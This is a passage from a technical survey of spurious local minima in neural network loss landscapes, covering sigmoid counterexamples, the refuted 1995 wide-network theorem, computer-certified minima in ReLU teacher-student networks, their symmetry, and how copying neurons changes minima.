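$$\frac{D_1^2+D_2^2}{192}+\frac{(D_1+D_2)^2}{256}.$$

Both are positive. To check the expansion, we can raise one hidden weight of each neuron by 0.5 and lower the other by 0.5, which makes $D_1=D_2=1$. The formula predicts a loss of 0.3594, and direct calculation gives 0.3592.

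For the third condition, Yun and colleagues choose hidden weights $(0,-\ln3)$ and $(-\ln3,-\ln7)$:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Network output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | 0.366 | 0.179 | 1 | 1 |

The output weights are about 128.7 and −257.5. They must be large because the two ratios differ only slightly, and the network amplifies this difference to 1.

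The sigmoid curves upward at negative inputs. With positive output weights, a tilted neuron therefore returns less at the midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends, while the labels require more. The same construction does not quite work for tanh when the constant is zero, because tanh curves toward zero on both sides. A neuron that bends away from the peak then contributes negatively to the output, and two such neurons cannot add up to $\tfrac13$. Yun and colleagues use output weights 1 and $-\tfrac13$ at a point where tanh equals $\tfrac12$. The first neuron bends toward the peak, but any tilt that exploits this raises the loss overall.

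The conditions also hold for arctan, the quadratic $z^2$, the exponential linear unit, and a rescaled version of that unit. For ReLU-like activations, the second condition fails because the curvature is zero, but a separate proof gives the same result for this dataset.

### The 1995 theorem about wide networks

This example has fewer neurons than training examples. For years, researchers thought it was proven that networks with enough sigmoid neurons have no spurious minima. Yu and Chen (1995), in *On the local minima free condition of backpropagation learning*, stated that for $P$ distinct inputs and a network with $P-1$ sigmoid neurons plus one "dummy" neuron, every suboptimal equilibrium of training is unstable in the sense of Lyapunov. This means that some training runs that start arbitrarily close to the equilibrium move away from it. In the more direct version given by Sun and colleagues,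 every local minimum is global if a sigmoid network has at least as many neurons as examples and some input coordinate has a different value in every example.

The argument has three steps:

1. If the lists of hidden outputs on the $n$ examples are linearly independent, the output weights alone can fit any labels. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it falls steadily along a straight line to zero.
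2. If the lists are not independent, an arbitrarily small change in the hidden weights makes them so.
3. Arbitrarily close to any point there is therefore another point from which the loss falls steadily to zero, so no point is a spurious local minimum.

The first two steps are correct, but Li and colleagues noticed that the conclusion in the third does not follow. The small change in step 2 can itself raise the loss, and the path in step 1 may have to go a long way before the loss falls below its original value.

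Sun and colleagues illustrate the gap with a single neuron whose activation is $\phi(z)=-(z-1)^2/8$. The loss is $(1-v\phi(w))^2$. At $v=w=1$ the neuron outputs 0 and the loss is 1. Since $\phi$ is never positive, the loss is at least 1 wherever $v$ is positive, so the point is a local minimum. Raising $w$ to 1.1 increases the loss to about 1.0025. Lowering $v$ from there reduces the loss, which falls below 1 once $v$ is negative and reaches zero only at $v=-800$.

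Gradient descent does not take this path. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, $v^2-\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ stays constant. From $v=1$, $w=1.1$, training therefore returns to $w=1$ with $v\approx0.9975$ and stops at a loss of 1, so a nearby descending path does not necessarily make a point unstable.

This example disproves the inference but not the theorem, because $\phi$ is not a sigmoid. Sun and colleagues report that with one neuron and one training example, spurious minima exist only if the activation equals zero at one of its own local minima or maxima, which never happens with a sigmoid. The repaired argument still proves the weaker result that wide networks have no spurious plateaus surrounded on all sides by higher loss.

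### A construction for any width

The theorem itself is also false. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Almost All Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, constructed counterexamples for networks of any width and depth. The paper's first version required enough neurons to fit the data. The revised version, *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, requires only two neurons in the last hidden layer.

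The activation must be twice differentiable around some point $a$ at which its value, slope and curvature are all nonzero. The sigmoid, the exponential linear unit and smooth relatives of the ReLU such as softplus and Swish meet this condition. "Almost all" activations means that any continuous function can be approximated arbitrarily closely by one that meets the condition.

The inputs can be almost any set of more than $\tfrac12d^2+\tfrac32d$ points, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. This means at least three examples for $d=1$ and at least 66 for $d=10$. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so the condition would require about 4.7 million examples. The theorem does not cover CIFAR-10 because its training set has only 50,000.

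For a shallow network, the construction has four steps:

1. Set every hidden weight to zero, every bias to $a$ and every output weight to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of neurons. The network then outputs $\sigma(a)$ on every example.
2. Choose the labels so that the errors add up to zero, and so do their products with each input coordinate and with each product of two different coordinates. The sum of the errors times each squared coordinate must have the same sign as $\sigma''(a)$. There are labels that satisfy all of this because, for almost all inputs, these lists of numbers are linearly independent.
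3. Expand the output after a small change in the weights. The errors cancel every constant and linear term, and what remains of $\sum_i r_it_i$ is positive or zero. The loss therefore cannot fall.
4. To find a lower loss elsewhere, move the weights of one neuron so that the errors times its outputs have a positive sum. Give it a small negative output weight and let the other neurons keep the output at $\sigma(a)$. The loss falls in proportion to the size of the negative weight.

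In deep networks, Ding and colleagues choose the biases so that every neuron in every layer receives $a$.

The three-point dataset of Yun and colleagues is an example of this. Its inputs lie on a line, and a neuron's output depends only on the position along that line, which is −1 for $(0,1)$, 0 for the midpoint and 1 for $(1,0)$. The labels at these positions are 0, 1 and 0. At $a=-\ln2$, the sigmoid equals $\tfrac13$ and curves upward, and the errors are $\tfrac13$, $-\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$. The errors sum to zero, as do their products with the positions, and their products with the squared positions sum to $\tfrac23$. The labels therefore satisfy every requirement, and the halved loss is again $\tfrac13$, now for any number of neurons.

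A short convexity argument can replace the Taylor expansion here. Suppose that every output weight is positive or zero and that the input to every neuron is negative or zero on all three examples. The sigmoid is convex on negative numbers, so the network is a convex function between −1 and 1, and its value at 0 is at most the average of its values at −1 and 1. The best fit to the labels 0, 1, 0 under this constraint is the constant $\tfrac13$. The loss is therefore at least $\tfrac13$ throughout this unbounded region of weight space, although two neurons are enough to reach zero loss elsewhere.

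With three or more neurons, this contradicts the theorem as Sun and colleagues state it. It also contradicts the claim about instability. At a minimum with positive output weights and negative biases, the loss curves upward in every direction that leaves the set of equally good minima, so gradient flow from a nearby start ends at a nearby point of the same set.

Few random starts lie in the region where the convexity argument applies. If a neuron's three parameters are independent standard normal numbers, it satisfies the conditions with probability $\tfrac18$, so ten neurons all satisfy them in about one run in a billion. Starts outside the region could still end at one of these minima. With at least two neurons, it is also possible to leave these minima without the loss ever rising, by shifting the whole output onto one neuron, tilting the other while its output weight is zero, and then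 making that weight slightly negative.

*Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) also proves that sigmoid networks of any width can have spurious minima. Its proof starts from a network with one hidden neuron and adds neurons with the same incoming weights.

### Which labels have spurious minima

The results for smooth activations are weaker than those for activations with a straight segment, mainly because they cover fewer labels.

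| Labels | Activation | Inputs | Neurons | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice | Sigmoid, tanh, arctan and others | Three fixed points | Two | Yun and colleagues |
| At least one choice for almost every set of inputs | Nonzero value, slope and curvature at some point | More than $\tfrac12d^2+\tfrac32d$ examples | Two or more | Ding and colleagues |
| An open set for almost every set of inputs | Sigmoid | One coordinate, at least six examples | At least as many as examples | Ding and colleagues |
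| Almost all | Any with a straight segment, except a polynomial | Any that no linear function plus constant fits | Two or more | Christof and Kowalczyk |

None of these results covers every choice of labels. Even the last one excludes labels that a linear function plus a constant fits exactly.

The labels in the second row satisfy exact equations, so they have zero volume in the space of all labels. Ding and colleagues consider such labels enough for their purpose because the usual theorems about wide networks put no condition on the labels. One bad choice of labels for each set of inputs therefore shows that the assumptions of those theorems cannot rule out spurious minima.

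With three examples and a sigmoid, the exact equations are unavoidable. Suppose a neuron has a nonzero hidden weight $w$ and a nonzero output weight, and let $z_i=wx_i+b$. At a critical point,

$$\sum_i r_i\sigma(z_i)=0,\qquad \sum_i r_i\sigma'(z_i)=0,\qquad \sum_i r_i\sigma'(z_i)\,x_i=0 .$$

These three equations for the three errors have only the zero solution, unless some combination $A\sigma(z)+B\sigma'(z)+C\sigma'(z)x$ vanishes on all three examples. Dividing by $\sigma'(z)$ gives $A(1+e^{wx+b})+B+Cx$. If $A$ is not zero, this function of $x$ curves in only one direction and has at most two zeros. If $A$ is zero, it is a straight line and has at most one.

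If a neuron's output weight is zero, its hidden weight and bias can shift, without changing the loss, to values at which a small output weight lowers the loss. At a spurious minimum, every hidden weight must therefore be zero, so the network's output is constant. This is possible only if the least-squares line through the three examples is horizontal. If the label of $(1,0)$ changes from 0 to 0.01, the line is no longer horizontal, and a sigmoid network of any width has no spurious minimum at finite weights.

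With at least six examples, Ding and colleagues can construct minima that survive small changes in the data. The proof covers one input coordinate and has four stages:

1. Give all neurons the same nonzero $w$ and the same $b$, and give all output weights the same sign. Choose labels whose errors satisfy the three equations above and also $\sum_i r_i\sigma''(z_i)x_i=0$. If the output weights are positive, $\sum_i r_i\sigma''(z_i)$ and $\sum_i r_i\sigma''(z_i)x_i^2$ must be positive too. Six conditions require six linearly independent lists of numbers, and hence at least six examples.
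2. Merge the neurons into one by adding up their output weights. For the resulting one-neuron network, the point is a strict local minimum.
3. Change the inputs and labels slightly. A strict minimum persists with slightly different weights.
4. Split the neuron again into as many copies as the wide network has, dividing its output weight among them in positive shares.

The third stage would fail for the minima with zero hidden weights. At such a point in a one-neuron network, changing the bias or the output weight only shifts the constant output, so no small adjustment can compensate for a label change that tilts the least-squares line. With a nonzero hidden weight, the three parameters have different effects and can be adjusted to fit the new data.

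The fourth stage works because any small change in the single neuron's weights changes its outputs by amounts $t_i$ with $\sum_i r_it_i \ge 0$, and this still holds after small changes in the data. In the wide network, the total change in the output is a weighted sum of such changes, one for each copy of the neuron, so it also satisfies $\sum_i r_it_i \ge 0$. The loss therefore cannot fall. A network with at least as many sigmoid neurons as examples can fit any labels on distinct inputs, so the minimum is spurious.

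The proof does not estimate the size of the open set of labels, which may be a tiny ball around the constructed labels. It therefore does not show that an ordinary dataset with noisy labels has such a minimum. *Suboptimal Local Minima Exist for Wide Neural Networks with Smooth Activations* (2022), the journal version, concludes that spurious minima are common in wide networks, but for smooth activations this is better supported across inputs and activations than across labels. According to Sun and colleagues, it is unknown whether a suitable choice of labels, such as smoothed labels, can eliminate these minima.

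## Computer-assisted proofs for networks that learn from a teacher network

Safran and Shamir found spurious minima that gradient descent reaches, using labels from a teacher network that the student can copy exactly. By contrast, the constructions for smooth activations need specially chosen labels, and training rarely reaches the minima at the least-squares fit. Nobody has an exact formula for Safran and Shamir's minima, so a computer has to complete the proof.

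### The loss in closed form

The teacher has $k$ neurons with weight vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$. These vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are perpendicular. The student has $n$ neurons with weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_n$. Neither network has biases, and all output weights equal 1. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and training minimizes the population loss

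$$F(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,w_i\cdot x)-\sum_{j=1}^k\max(0,v_j\cdot x)\Big)^2\Big].$$

If $n=k$, the loss is zero when the student's vectors equal the teacher's in any order.

Expanding the square leaves expectations of products of two ReLUs. Each depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,w\cdot x)\max(0,v\cdot x)\big]=\frac{\|w\|\,\|v\|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

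The formula can be derived from the input's projection onto the plane that contains $w$ and $v$. This projection points in a uniformly random direction, and its squared length averages 2. Both neurons are active when it lies in a wedge of angle $\pi-\theta$, and integrating the product of the two cosines over this wedge gives the formula. For unit vectors, the result is $\tfrac12$ if they are equal, $\tfrac1{2\pi}$ if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite.

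The loss is therefore a finite sum over pairs of vectors, and so is its gradient:

$$\nabla_{w_i}F=\tfrac12w_i+\sum_{j\ne i}g(w_i,w_j)-\sum_{j}g(w_i,v_j),\qquad g(w,v)=\frac1{2\pi}\Big(\|v\|\sin\theta\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}+(\pi-\theta)\,v\Big).$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives equations that involve the angles between all the vectors. Safran and Shamir know of no formula for the solutions and suggest that none may exist.

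### Trapping a minimum in a small ball

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until the gradient for each neuron was at most $10^{-9}$. They then proved that an exact minimum lies nearby, using three numbers:

1. $\varepsilon$, an upper bound on the length of the gradient at the point found.
2. $\lambda$, a positive lower bound on the eigenvalues of the Hessian there.
3. $B$, an upper bound on the third derivative in any direction, throughout a ball around the point.

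Let $F_0$ be the loss at the point found. By Taylor's theorem, the loss at distance $t$ in any direction is at least

$$F_0-\varepsilon t+\tfrac12\lambda t^2-\tfrac16Bt^3 .$$

Close to the center, the slope term can make this lower than $F_0$, and far away the cubic term can. If $9\lambda^2\ge25B\varepsilon$, the bound is higher than $F_0$ at the distance

$$r=\frac{3\lambda-\sqrt{9\lambda^2-25B\varepsilon}}{2B}.$$

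Every point on the sphere of radius $r$ then has a higher loss than the center. The loss is continuous, so it has a lowest point in the closed ball. That point cannot lie on the sphere, so it is a local minimum within distance $r$ of the point found. For very small $\varepsilon$, $r$ is about $2\varepsilon/\lambda$.

Sontag and Sussmann used the same idea for their binary dataset, but their lemma requires a bound on the curvature throughout the ball. Here, that bound follows from the curvature at one point and the bound $B$. The loss must also have third derivatives everywhere in the ball. These derivatives do not exist where a neuron's weights are all zero or two neurons are identical, so Safran and Shamir checked that no ball contains such a point.

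A second lemma bounds how much the loss can change inside the ball. If $F_0$ exceeds that bound, the loss at the minimum must be positive, so the minimum is not global.

Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, so it cannot prove these inequalities. Safran and Shamir instead used software that guarantees a chosen number of correct digits. The hardest part was bounding the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which has 400 rows when the student has 20 neurons and 20 inputs. They first computed an approximate eigendecomposition $UDU^\top$ in ordinary arithmetic. They then used the guaranteed-precision software to measure how far this product is from the true Hessian and how far $U$ is from an orthogonal matrix. By Weyl's inequality, the eigenvalues of two symmetric matrices differ by no more than the size of the difference between the matrices. Subtracting the measured errors from the smallest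 diagonal entry of $D$ gives a guaranteed lower bound on the eigenvalues. Each check took from less than a minute to a few hours.

### The six-neuron minimum

The smallest case has six teacher neurons and six student neurons. Three of 1,000 runs ended at the same point up to the order of the neurons. If the teacher's vectors are the coordinate axes, the student's weights are, with one row per neuron,

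$$W\approx\begin{pmatrix}
-0.60&0.22&0.22&0.22&0.22&0.22\\
0.31&0.99&-0.05&-0.05&-0.05&-0.05\\
0.31&-0.05&0.99&-0.05&-0.05&-0.05\\
0.31&-0.05&-0.05&0.99&-0.05&-0.05\\
0.31&-0.05&-0.05&-0.05&0.99&-0.05\\
0.31&-0.05&-0.05&-0.05&-0.05&0.99
\end{pmatrix}.$$

The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least 0.0047, and putting the weights into the formula for the third-derivative bound gives $B\approx59$. With these values, the method would have worked for any gradient up to about $1.3\times10^{-7}$. An exact minimum lies within about $1.1\times10^{-7}$ of this point, and its loss is at least 0.025. By the second lemma, the loss changes by less than $10^{-12}$ inside the ball, which is far too little for it to reach zero.

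Five of the student's neurons nearly copy a teacher neuron. The first points mostly away from the one that is left, at an angle of about 140°. The identity

$$\max(0,z)=z+\max(0,-z)$$

shows how such a reversed neuron can still be useful. Write $z_j=v_j\cdot x$. The student supplies roughly $\max(0,-z_1)$ where the teacher has $\max(0,z_1)$, so the linear term $z_1$ is missing, and the other neurons have to provide it. Tilting a neuron slightly toward $v_1$, by an amount $a$, adds $az_1$ to its output when it is active, which is half of the time. If all $k-1$ neurons tilt by $a=2/(k-1)$, they add $z_1$ on average. For six neurons, this estimate is 0.4, and the actual tilt is 0.31.

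The compensation is imperfect because the number of active neurons varies from input to input. The remaining error has a variance of about $1/(k-1)$, which gives a loss of roughly $1/(2k)$ for large $k$. But the reversed neuron can't simply turn back, because the other neurons have adjusted to it.

This spurious minimum is not a bad fit. Its loss of 0.025 corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.05. The variance of the teacher's output is $6\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}\right)\approx2.05$, so the student leaves only about 2.5% of it unexplained.

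### Larger networks, more inputs and random teachers

Safran and Shamir certified spurious minima for every $n=k$ from 6 to 20, and for several students with one more neuron than the teacher. With fewer than six neurons, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum. For two neurons, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* that when the teacher's vectors are at most 90° apart, every critical point with both student vectors nonzero is either a global minimum or a saddle.

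The minima also exist when there are more inputs than teacher neurons. Giving each student neuron zero weight on the extra inputs leaves the loss unchanged and the gradient zero. Each extra input adds the same set of eigenvalues to the Hessian, so checking one extra input is enough. For the six-neuron minimum, the smallest of these eigenvalues is about 0.20, so the point remains a local minimum.

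The teacher's weight vectors need not be exactly orthonormal either. In high dimensions, random Gaussian vectors are almost perpendicular and almost equally long, so after a rotation and a rescaling, the loss for a random teacher differs only slightly from the loss for an orthonormal one. A strict minimum persists if the change in the loss is small enough. Safran and Shamir conclude that spurious minima exist for a random teacher with probability at least $1-e^{-cd}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $c$ is a positive constant.

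Training the output weights as well does not remove the minima. If neuron $i$ has an output weight $\alpha_i$ close to 1, it computes the same function as a neuron with output weight 1 and weight vector $\alpha_iw_i$. A small change in all the weights therefore cannot reach a lower loss than a small change in the vectors alone. The minima become flat instead of strict, because multiplying $w_i$ by a positive constant and dividing $\alpha_i$ by the same constant leaves the loss unchanged.

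### From the population loss to the training loss

These theorems concern the population loss, but training uses a finite sample. A strict minimum of the population loss also produces a minimum of the training loss if the sample is large enough. For $m$ random examples labeled by the teacher, define

$$L_m(w)=\frac1{2m}\sum_{s=1}^m\Big(\sum_i\max(0,w_i\cdot x_s)-\sum_j\max(0,v_j\cdot x_s)\Big)^2 .$$

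Let $w^*$ be the population minimum, and draw a small sphere around it on which $F$ is at least $F(w^*)+\mu$, for some $\mu>0$ smaller than $F(w^*)$. The argument has three steps:

1. As $m$ grows, the largest difference between $L_m$ and $F$ inside the sphere shrinks to zero. This uniform law of large numbers holds because each example's loss is continuous in the weights and, inside the sphere, at most a constant times $1+\|x\|^2$, which has a finite mean.
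2. Once the difference is below $\mu/2$ everywhere inside the sphere, $L_m$ has a local minimum there, as after any small enough change to a loss with a strict minimum.
3. The training loss at that minimum is above $F(w^*)-\mu/2$, which is positive. The teacher's own weights give zero loss on any sample, so the minimum is spurious.

The argument compares only values of the loss, so it holds even though the ReLU is not differentiable at zero. As $m$ grows, the probability that the training loss has such a minimum approaches one. Spurious minima therefore occur for random data that the student can fit exactly, even when the labels were not chosen to create these minima.

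For the six-neuron minimum, the gradient of the training loss at $w^*$ is typically about $1/\sqrt m$ with $m$ examples. The method requires a gradient below $1.3\times10^{-7}$, so a rough estimate is that the sample must have more than $10^{13}$ examples. The number actually needed is probably much lower, because $B$ adds up worst cases over all pairs of neurons.

*The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016) proved a stronger connection for smooth losses. With $p$ parameters in a bounded region and $m$ training examples, the gradient and Hessian of the training loss differ from those of the population loss by at most $\sqrt{p\log m/m}$, up to constants. If every Hessian eigenvalue of the population loss has absolute value at least $\eta$ wherever the gradient is close to zero, then with enough examples the critical points of the two losses correspond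 one to one. Each pair consists of two minima or two saddles, which lie within a distance proportional to $\tfrac1\eta\sqrt{p\log m/m}$ of each other.

Unlike the three-step argument, this theorem rules out extra minima that exist only in the training loss. But it requires the Hessian of each example's loss to vary smoothly with the weights. A ReLU network violates this condition because the gradient can jump when a neuron switches on for an example.

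Mei and colleagues applied their result to a sigmoid neuron trained with squared error on random labels, where a sigmoid neuron also gives the probability of label 1. If the number of examples is at least a constant times $d\log d$, then with high probability the training loss has only one local minimum in a bounded region around the origin. Auer and colleagues had asked whether natural data could give a single neuron exponentially many minima. For large samples from this model, the result rules this out within that region with high probability.

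### Why the minima look symmetric

The 36 entries of the six-neuron matrix take only five different values, and the other minima that Safran and Shamir found have similar patterns. *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models* (Arjevani and Field, 2019) explains these patterns through the symmetries of the loss.

Reordering the rows of $W$, which are the student's neurons, does not change the loss. Reordering the columns, which correspond to the input coordinates, does not change it either, because the Gaussian distribution treats all coordinates alike and the teacher's vectors are the coordinate axes, so the teacher still sums the same neurons in a different order. The symmetry of a particular matrix consists of the row and column reorderings that leave it unchanged.

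Reordering the rows and columns of the global minimum $W=I$, the identity matrix, in the same way leaves it unchanged. For six neurons, there are $6!=720$ such reorderings. Only the $5!=120$ that keep the first neuron in place leave the spurious matrix unchanged. No group of reorderings lies strictly between these two groups, so the spurious minimum loses as little symmetry as possible. Arjevani and Field call this pattern the principle of least symmetry breaking.

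The symmetry of the loss explains part of the principle. If a reordering leaves $W$ unchanged, it also leaves the gradient at $W$ unchanged. Gradient descent from a symmetric matrix therefore stays among symmetric matrices, and a critical point of the loss restricted to those matrices is a critical point of the full loss. This explains why symmetric critical points exist, but not why random starts lead to them. A strictly convex loss would have a single minimum with the full symmetry, but a non-convex loss need not.

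The rest of the evidence is experimental. When Arjevani and Field doubled the length of half of the teacher's vectors, which reduces the teacher's symmetry, the patterns in the student's weights changed as the principle predicts. The patterns also appeared with inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, but not with inputs between 0 and 2. The loss has the same reordering symmetries in both cases, so these symmetries alone do not force the minima to be symmetric.

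### Families of minima for any number of neurons

Symmetry makes it possible to analyze the minima without a computer search. Every matrix with the symmetry of the six-neuron minimum has the same pattern of five values, however large $k$ is. Finding a critical point with this symmetry means solving five equations in five unknowns, where $k$ is a parameter that need not be a whole number. *Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network* (2020) expresses the solutions as power series in $1/\sqrt k$. The calculation starts from the limit of infinite $k$, where the entries are 1, −1 and 0. The implicit function theorem, which follows a known solution of a set of equations as a parameter changes, then extends the solution to finite $k$.

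For one reversed neuron, the other neurons tilt toward the missing teacher vector by about $2/k$, as in the estimate above. The reversed neuron also has a weight of about $4/(\pi k)$ on every other input, which offsets part of the fluctuation and lowers the loss from $\tfrac1{2k}$ to

$$\Big(\frac12-\frac2{\pi^2}\Big)\frac1k\approx\frac{0.297}{k}.$$

At $k=6$, the two formulas for the weights give 0.33 and 0.21, close to the actual 0.31 and 0.22. The loss approximation is still poor at this size. It gives 0.050, twice the true value.

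*Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2021) lists six families of spurious minima for networks with $k\ge9$ neurons, $k$ inputs and trainable output weights. In the table, the number of copies is the number of different matrices that reordering produces.

| Reversed neurons | Copies | Loss for large $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | $k!$ | 0 |
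| 1 | $k\cdot k!$ | $0.297/k$ |
| 2 | $\binom k2\,k!$ | $0.595/k$ |
| 3 | $\binom k3\,k!$ | $0.892/k$ |
| $k-2$ | $\binom k2\,k!$ | about 0.18 |
| $k-1$ | $k\cdot k!$ | about 0.18 |
| $k$ | $k!$ | about 0.18 |

When only a few neurons are reversed, each adds about $0.297/k$ to the loss, so the loss tends to zero as the network grows. When all or nearly all are reversed, the loss tends to $\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi$ instead. Training from ordinary random initialization rarely ends in these worse families. Huang and colleagues also order the minima by the number of reversed neurons and match them to Arjevani and Field's symmetry classes.

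Treating $k$ as a continuous number also explains why the searches found nothing below six neurons. Arjevani and Field calculated that the critical points with one reversed neuron are saddles for small $k$ and become minima at $k\approx5.71$. This fits the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at Safran and Shamir's minima, which averages 0.021 for eight neurons, 0.014 for seven and 0.0047 for six, so it would reach zero between five and six.

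### Exact curvature

With $k$ inputs, the Hessian has $k^2$ eigenvalues, but Arjevani and Field (2020) showed in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models* that symmetry limits how many of them can differ. If a symmetry of the minimum turns one direction into another, the loss must curve equally in both. The directions fall into a few kinds, and the number of kinds does not grow with $k$. The Hessian has six distinct eigenvalues at the global minimum and twelve at the minimum with one reversed neuron.

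The two most common eigenvalues at the global minimum take only a few lines to derive. Let $A$ be a small change in the weights, with entry $a_{ij}$ for neuron $i$ and input $j$. The error at the global minimum is zero, so the curvature along $A$ is the mean square of the change in output. For every $A$ with a zero diagonal and columns that sum to zero, this works out to

$$\tfrac14\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2+\tfrac1{2\pi}\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}a_{ji}.$$

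If $A$ is symmetric, the two sums are equal and the eigenvalue is $\tfrac14+\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.409$. If $A$ is antisymmetric, the second sum is the negative of the first and the eigenvalue is $\tfrac14-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.091$. These two kinds of directions account for all but about $2k$ of the $k^2$ eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalues grow with $k$, and about $k$ of them are close to $k/4$.

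The minimum with one reversed neuron has almost the same spectrum as the global minimum. Its two most common eigenvalues are lower by about $1/(\pi k)$, and about $k$ of its eigenvalues are close to $k/4$ at both minima. In the family with all neurons reversed, every eigenvalue is within order $1/\sqrt k$ of its counterpart at the global minimum. The student's vectors in that family are approximately the teacher's vectors rotated half a turn around their average direction, so they remain nearly perpendicular to one another.

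The similar spectra are evidence against the idea that good minima are flat and bad ones are sharp. The largest stable step size depends only on the largest eigenvalue, so for large $k$ it is nearly the same at the spurious and the global minima. A step large enough to drive training out of these spurious minima would therefore make the global minimum unstable too.

In small networks, the Hessian spectra at the global and spurious minima still differ. With six neurons, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.091 at the global minimum and 0.0047 at the spurious one, so the spurious minimum's flattest direction is flatter than the global minimum's.

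## What happens to a local minimum when neurons are added

Practitioners usually train networks with more neurons than the task needs, so it matters whether a spurious minimum of a small network remains a minimum when neurons are added. Every minimum of a small network corresponds to a set of critical points in the larger one, because the larger network can include a copy of a neuron and still compute the same function. A calculation at the small network's minimum shows whether those points are also minima.

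### Copying a neuron

Suppose a shallow network is at a critical point, and one of its neurons has hidden weights $w$ (including the bias, as the weight of a constant input) and a nonzero output weight $v$. If we replace this neuron with two that both have hidden weights $w$ and whose output weights are $\lambda v$ and $(1-\lambda)v$, their contributions add up to the old one, so the network's outputs and loss stay the same. The gradient also stays zero, because the slope in each copy's output weight equals the old neuron's slope, and the slope in its hidden weights is the old one multiplied by $\lambda$ or $1-\lambda$. Fukumizu and Amari showed in this way that one critical point becomes a line of critical points, one for each real number $\lambda$.

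To find out whether these points are minima, move the copies apart. Change their hidden weights by $(1-\lambda)u$ and $-\lambda u$, so that the first-order effects on the output cancel. With errors $r_i$ and half the sum of squared errors as the loss, the leading change in the loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\,u^\top H u,\qquad H=v\sum_i r_i\,\sigma''(w\cdot x_i)\,x_ix_i^\top .$$

Other small changes add nothing new. Moving the copies together, or changing their total output weight, has the same second-order effect as in the small network. Shifting output weight from one copy to the other has no effect at all. No second-order term mixes these changes with $u$. If the small network's Hessian has only positive eigenvalues at the original minimum, there are therefore three main cases:

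- If $H$ has both positive and negative eigenvalues, every point on the line is a saddle.
- If all eigenvalues of $H$ are positive, the points with $0<\lambda<1$ are local minima and the points with $\lambda<0$ or $\lambda>1$ are saddles.
- If all eigenvalues of $H$ are negative, the points with $\lambda<0$ or $\lambda>1$ are local minima and the points with $0<\lambda<1$ are saddles.

Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, classify these points for smooth activations and any number of copies, using a curvature matrix they call the inner Hessian. The formula above extends to several copies whose shares of the output weight add to 1. If $H$ is positive definite, the minima are the points where every share is positive. If $H$ is negative definite, they are the points where exactly one share is positive and the rest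 are negative. Ding and colleagues also prove that copying a neuron at a saddle gives only saddles, since every change that lowers the loss in the small network is still possible in the larger one. A copied minimum that stops being a minimum always becomes a saddle, never a maximum, because the loss is convex in the output weights, as *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* points out.

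### An example with exponential neurons

With the activation $\sigma(z)=e^z$, a network with one neuron and no bias computes $ve^{wx}$. At $v=1$ and $w=\ln2$, it outputs $\tfrac12$, 1 and 2 on training examples at $x=-1,0,1$. These parameters are a strict local minimum of the training loss for both sets of labels in the table.

| Labels | Errors | $H$ | Copies that are local minima |
|---|---|---|---|
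| $0,\ \tfrac32,\ \tfrac{15}8$ | $\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac12,\ \tfrac18$ | $\tfrac12$ | $0<\lambda<1$ |
| $1,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac{17}8$ | $-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ -\tfrac18$ | $-\tfrac12$ | $\lambda<0$ or $\lambda>1$ |

An inequality explains the result for the labels in the first row. Any sum of exponentials with positive output weights satisfies $f(0)^2\le f(-1)f(1)$, with equality for a single exponential. The labels violate this inequality, since they give $\tfrac94$ on the left and 0 on the right. Moving two copies with positive output weights apart therefore takes the outputs further from the labels. The two-neuron network can fit the labels exactly, but only with output weights of opposite signs, as in $2-\tfrac12\cdot4^{-x}$. The minima with $0<\lambda<1$ have a loss of $\tfrac{33}{128}\approx0.26$, so they are spurious.

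A path on which the loss never rises leads out of these minima, as it does for the sigmoid minima constructed for any width. The path first moves all of one copy's output weight to another copy, then changes the first copy's hidden weight, and finally makes its output weight slightly negative.

### How often training stops at copied neurons

Gradient flow sometimes ends at such points in small networks. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025), Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues trained networks with one to five hidden neurons and no biases on a regression task with two inputs. Depending on the width, 10% to 30% of random starts ended with at least two neurons sharing the same hidden weights. When they added biases, almost all of these minima disappeared. One likely reason is that a bias adds a row and a column to $H$, which makes it less likely that all its eigenvalues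 have the same sign.

Martinelli and colleagues also found that training often ends near these lines without being on them. They call the places where it ends channels to infinity. In a channel, the hidden weights of two neurons approach each other while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The pair then approaches

$$c\,\sigma(w\cdot x)+(a\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x),$$

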